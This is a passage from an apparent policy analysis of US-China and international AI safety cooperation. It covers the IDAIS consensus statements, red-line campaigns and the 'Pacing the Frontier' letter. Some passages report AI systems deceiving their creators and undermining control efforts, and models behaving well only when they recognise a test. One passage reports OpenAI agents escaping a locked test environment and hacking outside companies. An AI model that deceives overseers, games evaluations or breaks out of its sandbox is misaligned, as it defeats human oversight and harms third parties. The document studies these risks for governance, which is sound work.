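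Sharing tests for dangerous abilities also carries risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of such an ability can guide someone who wants to build it. But if a country shares a warning without the method, its rival will find the warning hard to check and may suspect an attempt to slow it down. Verifiable audits might help by letting outsiders confirm the reported result. Researchers have also built early versions of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. If these worked reliably, a country could prove that it had found a danger without revealing the method.

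Incident reports raise a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues want shared reporting across all the main risks, including serious cyber-attacks that involve AI. Public databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss whatever companies have kept private. Countries could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details. After a cyber-attack, a useful report might describe what the AI agent did, which safeguards failed and how investigators noticed. It should leave out any unfixed software flaw, since another attacker could exploit it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* supports a similar proposal from Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, for the US and Chinese governments to share "limited information" about misuse and safety incidents.

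Experts could also compare assessments of risk-management frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and limit the dangers of their models. Several leading Western developers had published frameworks by early 2025, and a think tank under China's industry ministry had released voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could help set the criteria for judging such documents. Assessors can see whether a framework includes a threshold for biological weapons without access to the company's models. Checking whether the company follows its framework is more intrusive, because assessors may need internal records. For example, countries could agree on standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft, but each company would have to keep its actual defences confidential.

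### Objections from security and strategy

The main technical objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the usual example because it improved both safety and performance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the topic. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used is unlikely to help anyone build a better model. They add that some research may increase dangerous capabilities so much that a country should not do it even on its own.

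This reply is less convincing for research on the reliability and security of AI agents, one of the fastest-growing parts of the Singapore agenda. Bengio and colleagues say doubts about both are a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents, and call progress in this area "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". If they are right, the first company to make its agents reliable could sell many more of them, and would have a good commercial reason to keep its methods secret. The claim that safety gives little competitive advantage is more plausible for preventing biological attacks than for making agents dependable at work.

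Governments may worry even more about leaks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that "Track II" dialogues, in which experts meet unofficially, could spread knowledge of how to build AI with offensive uses. Even friendly countries have to be selective about what they share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) sorts what the British and American safety institutes know into "No Brainers", a "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information, which the two would probably not benefit from sharing with the network. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A list for a rival outside the network, such as China, would presumably have fewer "No Brainers".

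Supporters of cooperation often answer with Cold War examples. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the systems they protect, because developers apply them while training the model.

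The Open Skies Treaty is a closer parallel for verification. Its members let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with approved sensors whose resolution is limited to an agreed level. The host country may inspect the aircraft first. An AI agreement could limit inspectors in the same way, for instance by letting them confirm how much computing power a data centre used but not what it was used for. Such arrangements also depend on politics. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

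In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an opinion article for the newspaper China Daily, Castro (2025) cites work between American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. Much of the work on nuclear material came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the rivalry was much weaker, so it provides little evidence of what rivals will do at the height of a race. A summary from his think tank, ITIF, *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), lists red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as something the countries could cooperate on. Joint testing might require giving each side privileged access to the other's models, which is one of the dangers that led Bucknall and colleagues to rate evaluations as difficult.

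A rival might also take part for prestige or to steer the outcome, and change nothing at home. Bucknall and colleagues discuss only the second motive. World Trade Organization rules favour international technical standards over domestic ones. In their account, Chinese actors were largely responsible for getting certain standards adopted at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and Chinese actors then used these rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

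How much insincerity matters depends on what the countries exchange. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share some information about new threats and good practice while each improves its own safety work. It considers this far more important for now than getting both to do the same things. A country can use an accurate warning whatever the sender's motives. But a country that secretly breaks a promise to stop building a certain kind of system may gain an advantage, so rivals would want a way to verify such a promise before relying on it.

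ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* questions the Cold War comparison. The article considers China's current nuclear behaviour a better guide to AI, and China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls while it is behind. If so, China may refuse limits on AI until it catches up, but it could still accept a warning about a dangerous model. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that the two countries should look for areas where cooperation is "practical and mutually beneficial". It suggests organising their talks around misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse is probably the easiest topic to start with, since neither government wants terrorists to obtain a biological weapon.

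## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: what Chinese and Western scientists asked of governments

Sharing research and information does not oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model, so some scientists want to tell governments what to require of developers, as well as telling other researchers what to study. Chinese and Western scientists first did so together in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system. Stuart Russell agreed that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems". Both remarks appear in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley.

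These scientists argue that nobody yet knows how to control the very advanced systems companies expect to build, and that governments have a duty to rein in reckless competition to build them. The Singapore Consensus proposes research to fill these gaps in knowledge. The scientists want that research too, but until it succeeds, they would require developers to prove that a system is safe and let public authorities decide whether the proof is good enough.

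Six of the eight people who planned the Singapore Consensus have also signed at least one of the statements to governments: Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin.

### How the dialogues work

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao founded in 2023. Yao, a Turing Award winner like Bengio, is dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI. Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he founded a research institute at Tsinghua.

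*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first meeting with Russell's group and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now organises the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

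Each time, at most a few dozen people meet in private for several days and sign a joint statement. They usually present it straight away to people with more political influence. In Beijing and Shanghai they met senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. IDAIS's own history of the series, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but it names none of them and mentions no promises from them.

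Zhang went further after Venice, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations (quoted in FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). He is a founder of the series and did not name a policy, so his remark is weak evidence that the statements influenced governments.

### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

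The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The 19 signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Their most distinctive demand was that leading developers spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They also wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits, and order the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. But they did not define the red lines, and nobody can reliably shut down every copy of an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

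IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, signed in Beijing in March 2024, lists five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyber-attacks on its own. No system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", or be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. To enforce these limits, the signatories proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard. They also repeated the call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety.

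The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with how governments would know that a system was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. National safety authorities would prepare together for emergencies, for example by agreeing on incident reports and on "tripwires" that call for a response. A developer whose model passed a certain level of ability would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. New global funds would pay for independent research on safety and on ways for states to check what developers or other states claim about their systems.

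The safety case is probably the most demanding of these proposals. The signatories accepted that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety, and the Singapore Consensus reached much the same conclusion the next year. If no developer can produce a convincing safety case for its most advanced systems, a government that strictly enforced the rule would in effect ban those systems until the science improved.

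### Shanghai: evidence that AI systems deceive

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future danger, but the signatories in Shanghai wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS, they supported this with several examples and case studies of deception.

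It is easier to show that a model can deceive its developers than that it tends to. Testers can check whether it can by telling it to try. To find out whether it does so unprompted, researchers often rely on artificial situations, and the results may be a poor guide to how often the system would deceive people in ordinary use. The Singapore Consensus had described similar behaviour two months earlier, but did not consider the systems of the time capable enough to escape human control.

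The Shanghai signatories' main warning was about later systems, so it was compatible with that judgement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) quotes them as seeing growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". Existing experiments support part of this argument by showing that training can produce deceptive behaviour that the developer did not want. Experts disagreed about the forecast that this behaviour will become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

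The signatories made three demands:

- Governments should require developers of advanced models to carry out rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming, and to monitor their models both before and after release.
- Countries should agree on "global verifiable red lines", and an international body would coordinate standards and check that countries and companies kept to them.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished system.

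The first demand is harder to meet if the evidence of deception is right. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, so a developer would also need to monitor the model in use.

The second request goes beyond the Beijing list because someone must be able to check whether each red line has been crossed. An inspector might be able to confirm that a system had copied itself to another computer without permission, but probably could not say when it had gained "undue" influence. The World Economic Forum (2025) separates red lines for what people do with AI from those for what AI systems do on their own. The Beijing list mixed the two, while the Shanghai wording is about the systems' own actions. A separate public appeal in 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, also asked governments for binding limits.

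The Shanghai statement has 32 signatories, not all of them scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, signed along with all four founders of the dialogues. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and governance researchers from Tsinghua, Oxford, Cambridge and Johns Hopkins. Signatories with ties to AI companies included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed, as did three employees of the Safe AI Forum. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list, although two of his researchers are.

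Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation whose head also signed, saw the statement as a sign of growing agreement among leading experts about extreme risks, and added that much of the content repeated earlier statements. The Oxford signatories had asked in 2023 for AI to be kept aligned and under human control, although *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, presents the Shanghai statement as the first global call for both.

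### London: a one-year forecast about cyber-attacks

At the fifth dialogue, the scientists' main subject shifted from AI systems that deceive their makers to people who misuse AI. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance centre at Oxford University organised the meeting, which took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four founders signed the London declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

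The signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyber-attack abilities "within the next year". The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives two reasons: AI lets less skilled people cause harm, and it increases the harm that any attacker can do. Attacks that shut down hospitals, power grids or air traffic control used to require a well-resourced organisation. By the signatories' account, the most advanced systems could already do weeks of an expert team's coding work in hours, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

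The signatories thought that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it below a "societal" scale. They did not define that scale or say which state-level abilities they meant, so the forecast is hard to score. A government agency might once have needed a skilled team to find an unknown flaw in a browser. If that counts as a state-level ability, the forecast comes true as soon as the public can use a model that does it. Forecasting that almost anyone could soon run a long, secret campaign against a power grid would be much bolder, because that also requires planning and money.

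The International AI Safety Report, published two months before the meeting, found that AI helped attackers with many individual steps, but that nobody had reported AI carrying out an entire attack on its own. In tests, AI agents still lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). These findings don't rule out the London forecast, because an unskilled person could guide an AI system through the steps it cannot yet manage alone.

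By July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) was describing the use of AI in cyberspace as an "industrial-scale capability". It wrote in a white paper that criminals and state-affiliated groups were trying to use both proprietary and open-weight models for entire attacks. This is the direction the scientists had predicted, but the attempts may not have succeeded, and state-affiliated hackers may already have had state-level abilities. The chair's statement from that month's World AI Conference, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), also treats frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure. This suggests the concern had reached official circles in China, but it does not show what attackers could do. The forecast runs until April 2027, and events in its first months make it more plausible but do not confirm it.

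#### What London asked for on cyber-attacks

The central proposal is a procedure for releasing powerful models. Governments and developers would agree on a level of cyber ability that triggers testing before release. If the tests raised concerns, the developer would delay wider access and first give the model to vetted defenders, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. After release, the developer would check the identity of people who wanted the most dangerous functions and watch for misuse.

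The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to set the thresholds and delays, rather than relying on voluntary promises alone. They did not say whether this meant a treaty, national laws or contracts with companies. They considered delay most important for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after release.

Governments also had work of their own to do:

- strengthen critical systems such as hospitals and water supplies, with help from national cybersecurity agencies
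- build the capacity to test frontier models for cyber-attack abilities
- share signs of AI-enabled attacks with industry and with other leading AI countries
- pay for longer-term repairs, such as replacing old systems and translating code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors

China and the United States could follow that proposal without giving each other access to their models, because each leading AI country would develop its own ability to test them. The two countries would need more trust to share signs of attacks.

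#### What London asked for on biology

The signatories expected biological misuse to follow the same pattern more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Controlled studies had found that AI helped people write virology protocols much more than the internet alone did. The evidence from laboratory work was weaker, showing that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps". That falls far short of showing that novices could make a dangerous virus, but the signatories were asking governments to act before novices could.

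The signatories wanted developers to combine several safeguards, because attackers regularly get past each one. For private models, these would include identity checks and closer monitoring of users. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data to slow its spread while researchers work on something better.

The biological section also contains two of the most concrete requests to governments. The first is mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, which the signatories called an immediate priority. This request also appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The second is an oversight system modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Authorities would get early access to models that might give dangerous help, so developers would no longer be the only ones judging whether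 their models were too risky.

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ in places, although Tsinghua University presents the Chinese as the official translation. In the English version, "non-state actors" include criminal groups. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, which would exclude a criminal gang working with a government's approval. This difference could matter a great deal if officials tried to turn the statement into a legal agreement, because China and Western governments often disagree about whether particular hackers work for a state. The figures in the conclusion also differ, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English version and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese, but this looks like a slip.

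### What changed over the five statements

The table compares the main demands. For Shanghai, it covers the three that the organisers listed.

| Demand | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Developers satisfy regulators before release; outside audits | Developers prove that models will not cross red lines | Safety case and independent audits | Mandatory evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring | Tests before release above a cyber threshold; early official access for biology |
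| Red lines | Shut down any system that crosses one | Five specific lines | Early-warning thresholds below Beijing's lines | Lines that inspectors can verify | None; thresholds that can delay release |
| Registration of models | Yes | Yes, including training runs | Yes, under agreements between states | Not a main demand | No |
| Money for safety | At least one third of AI research budgets | At least one third | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | Research on safe design, with no target among the main demands | Public funding, with no target |
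| International machinery | A coordination process | Institutions with powers of enforcement | A body of national safety authorities | A body for standards and verification | Information-sharing between leading AI countries |

The signatories' most lasting demand has been that developers show an outside party, before release, that their models are safe. The signatories first made this demand more precise by moving from audits to a full safety case, then narrowed it in London to models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

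The Venice signatories soon replaced the one-third spending target with an unspecified fraction and gave no reason. Their proposal was better designed in one respect, because the money would go to independent researchers. A company that spent a third of its budget on safety could still choose questions that suited it or count work it would have done anyway.

One of the five red lines in the Beijing statement was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber-attacks on its own. Two years later, the signatories in London wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. By their account, AI had at least come close to crossing that line, but the London statement does not mention this or repeat the prohibition. Its signatories asked instead for testing, delay and controlled access, which governments can still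 use after a dangerous ability has appeared.

Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai, but the London text gave it only a brief warning at the end. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists, although it was not clear that he meant the problem that worries AI safety researchers.

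The London statement also named China and the United States as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, which the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements had not done. Its narrower focus on non-state attackers may have made its demands easier for the two countries to accept. Each can oppose terrorists and criminals without giving up its own cyber operations or weapons research, whereas a ban on systems that gain power or improve themselves would restrict the companies each government wants to win. However, this focus leaves out attacks by states, which can use the same models and have far more resources.

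### Pugwash as a model

Supporters compare the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that nuclear weapons might end the human race. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and they continued to meet for decades. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema on the Venice meeting, makes the comparison. It is not an independent assessment, because Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. The Beijing signatories also cited Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments as a precedent.

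In these dialogues, as in earlier unofficial diplomacy, scientists from rival countries get to know each other in private. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) studied that earlier diplomacy in *International AI safety dialogues* and called such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They wrote the study to help organisers run the meetings well, and Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The study gives reasons to try the method, but it cannot show that these dialogues have changed policy.

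Historians and participants have credited Pugwash with helping to prepare the ground for arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That influence is hard to separate from the governments' own interests, especially after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in 1962. Even if Pugwash did help, the treaty came six years after its first conference, while the London signatories were worried about the next twelve months.

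The scientists of the 1950s could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they did not have to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. In 2025, the evidence for loss of control came largely from experiments and had to support a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. The London statement fits the comparison better than the Shanghai one in this respect, because people already knew what a serious cyber-attack could do.

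Verification was a problem for Pugwash too. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly well. It did not ban underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Training an AI model produces no fallout that other countries could detect, and a company can do it in a data centre that looks like any other. Verification may therefore be harder for AI than it was for most nuclear tests, and the Venice proposal would fund research on it.

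The largest difference is who builds the technology. Governments owned nuclear weapons, so a few leaders could decide to stop testing them. Private companies build most advanced AI systems, so a government that wanted to keep an agreement would first have to make its own companies comply. The dialogues partly account for this, since company employees have signed several of the statements and executives have met the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai. But the signatures of Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo of StepFun in Shanghai did not bind their companies.

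## Scientists who called for limits on development

Several scientists behind the dialogues and the Singapore Consensus have also called for limits on AI development. They argue that researchers may need many years to learn how to test and control very advanced AI, while companies keep building more capable models. If so, even an excellent research agenda will come too late unless governments can slow or forbid the most dangerous work in the meantime.

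In autumn 2025, two public appeals called on governments to prohibit certain kinds of AI. In 2026, a letter from AI company employees and a research paper called only for the means to slow development if it became necessary.

### Two calls for prohibition in 2025

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, led the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, helped with the campaign. The signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They state as fact that some advanced AI systems have already behaved deceptively, but attribute to "many experts" the warning that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control.

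The call specifies no red lines, unlike the 2024 Beijing statement, which listed five. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, argued that even countries with no shared plan for using AI need to settle "what AI must never do" (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

At least four prominent Chinese academics signed: Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, and two of the founders of the dialogues, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng heads, also signed, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI developer Z.ai.

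A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark, published the much blunter *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement is a single sentence of 30 words. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

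The institute set no deadline and did not estimate the danger. It wrote only that companies' plans had raised concerns, from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". The people who want to build superintelligence would have to justify building it, so the ban would not depend on proof that such a disaster is likely.

Hinton, Bengio and many people from outside science signed the open letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

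### Two requests for the means to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

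The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not say what the tools should be.

They turned to a government because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Each company therefore has a reason to keep going as long as the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dawn Song, by then also a vice president at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and a US congressman backed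 it a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026).

The signatories asked only for the ability to slow AI development later. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) wrongly summarised the letter as a request to slow AI down until humans could be sure of controlling it. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories also disagreed about whether slowing down was necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether it ever would be, while his colleague Leo Gao thought that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Both could sign because they wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist.

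Two months later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out the employees' worries in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, none of them at a Chinese institution. They include Hinton, Bengio and Song, as well as Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

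The scientists use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would then do more of the research. Once they could match expert researchers at a similar running cost to today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. By Anthropic's own count, AI did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

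New discoveries make the AI workforce more productive, but the easy ones run out. Economists measure the balance between these two effects with *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI has fully automated the research, progress gradually slows when *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate when *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past AI progress with central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

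Other factors might well slow AI progress. Experiments need computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and concede that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would limit progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

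The paper says AI is "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, but only that this "could" set off an intelligence explosion. It presents human extinction as an extreme possibility, and argues that even an uncertain danger of this size justifies preparing now, because governments would have no time to design new rules once an explosion had begun.

Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and to consider placing independent auditors inside those companies. They also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research, which could include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's institute, GovAI, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Chan and colleagues warn, however,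 that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite.

### What a signature is worth

The organisers of an open letter usually write it first and then seek signatures. Thousands of people can sign because it takes only a few minutes. The text has to be short because every extra clause gives someone a reason to refuse. The participants in Singapore and at the dialogues worked on their texts together, so those are longer and more specific, but far fewer people have put their names to them.

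The table shows how the number of signatures on the three open letters grew. The launch figures are from The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, The Daily Beast, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The later figures are from the first two campaigns' websites and Deseret News.

| Open letter | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
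| Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 people and 70 organisations | More than 300 people and 90 organisations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | More than 2,000 people | 71,390 signatures |
| Pacing the Frontier | 1,134 employees | 1,376 employees by August 2026 |

The superintelligence statement has the most signatures, at 71,390, but it is the weakest evidence of scientific opinion because most of its signatories are probably members of the public. A petition by the campaign group Ekō supplied 5,000 of the signatures. The organisers of the red lines call invite only people and organisations of "significant standing or achievement", and they check each one before publishing the name.

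Signing may have been riskier for the AI company employees, since they were warning about their own employers' products. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. By one early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These small shares are weak evidence of the other employees' views, since they had had only a day to sign.

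### Do limits compete with research?

At least six of the eight people who planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus also signed the red lines call: Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Xue and Zhang. Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus, also signed the call and co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Hinton signed the Shanghai statement, both 2025 appeals and the paper.

A limit on AI development works only if someone can tell when a developer has reached it. If governments banned AI systems that can copy themselves without permission, regulators would need a test for that ability. Current tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, so a system could pass and still be able to copy itself.

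A ban on superintelligence is even harder to apply, since regulators would have to recognise the system before it was finished, by predicting from smaller models what a larger one could do. The ban would also end only when scientists agreed that the technology was safe, so it would be permanent unless safety research succeeded. Some signatories might be content with that, but the companies and governments that want the technology would not.

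A limit on computing power would need less science, because counting chips is easier than measuring intelligence. But Chan and colleagues mainly worry about better software, which could speed up AI research on computers companies already own. Their alternative, a limit on the growth of capabilities, depends on good measurements. CSET doubts that even better data would settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because experts with different assumptions can interpret the same data differently.

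Safety research and limits on development could still compete for political support. A government could fund safety research as an easy substitute for regulation, and officials who dislike calls for bans may become wary of a research agenda from the same scientists. The Singapore Consensus avoids some of this suspicion by leaving policy out.

### Objections to the calls

Critics have attacked "Pacing the Frontier" in particular for its vagueness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, went through it clause by clause and accused its writers of "softpedaling". He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" let readers picture today's hacking incidents while some signatories were thinking of machines that could replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI was rapidly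 improving itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. He argued that people who disagree about the size of the danger can all support preparations, and that a more explicit letter would have lost signatures. This is a fair defence of a first step, but the ambiguity also means a government could fund one small study of "tools" and claim to have done what the employees asked.

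The organisers of the red lines call respond to the same complaint by proposing that scientists and diplomats define the lines together, and they offer ten examples of what the lines might cover. Some are fairly clear, such as a ban on AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Others would need much more work, such as a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, because governments could argue for years about what counts as controlled. The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at all six workshops they convened. That is encouraging, although the workshops probably attracted people who already shared their concerns.

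For enforcement, they propose a treaty, national laws with licences and penalties, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest the network of AI safety institutes could help with inspections, but China was not a founding member, and the network has since narrowed its work to measurement and testing.

The organisers point out that rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But chemical stockpiles are much easier to find and count than AI models. The organisers' other examples include the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and the treaty against landmines, which many countries signed but the largest military powers did not. An AI treaty without the United States and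 China would not cover most of the companies it needed to restrain.

The organisers hope that by the end of 2026 a UN resolution will invite negotiations, or willing governments will start them with a joint statement. Either would fall well short of the appeal, whose signatories asked for a working, enforceable agreement by the same date.

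## The objections: no ranking, no commitments, contested risks

Sceptics doubt that such statements will achieve much, whether they ask for research or for limits. Apart from the worry that shared research could help a rival, their objections differ. Some want more safety research but find the Singapore Consensus too indiscriminate to guide it. Others think companies fail to use existing safety methods, or reject the view of AI behind much of the agenda.

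### A list without an order

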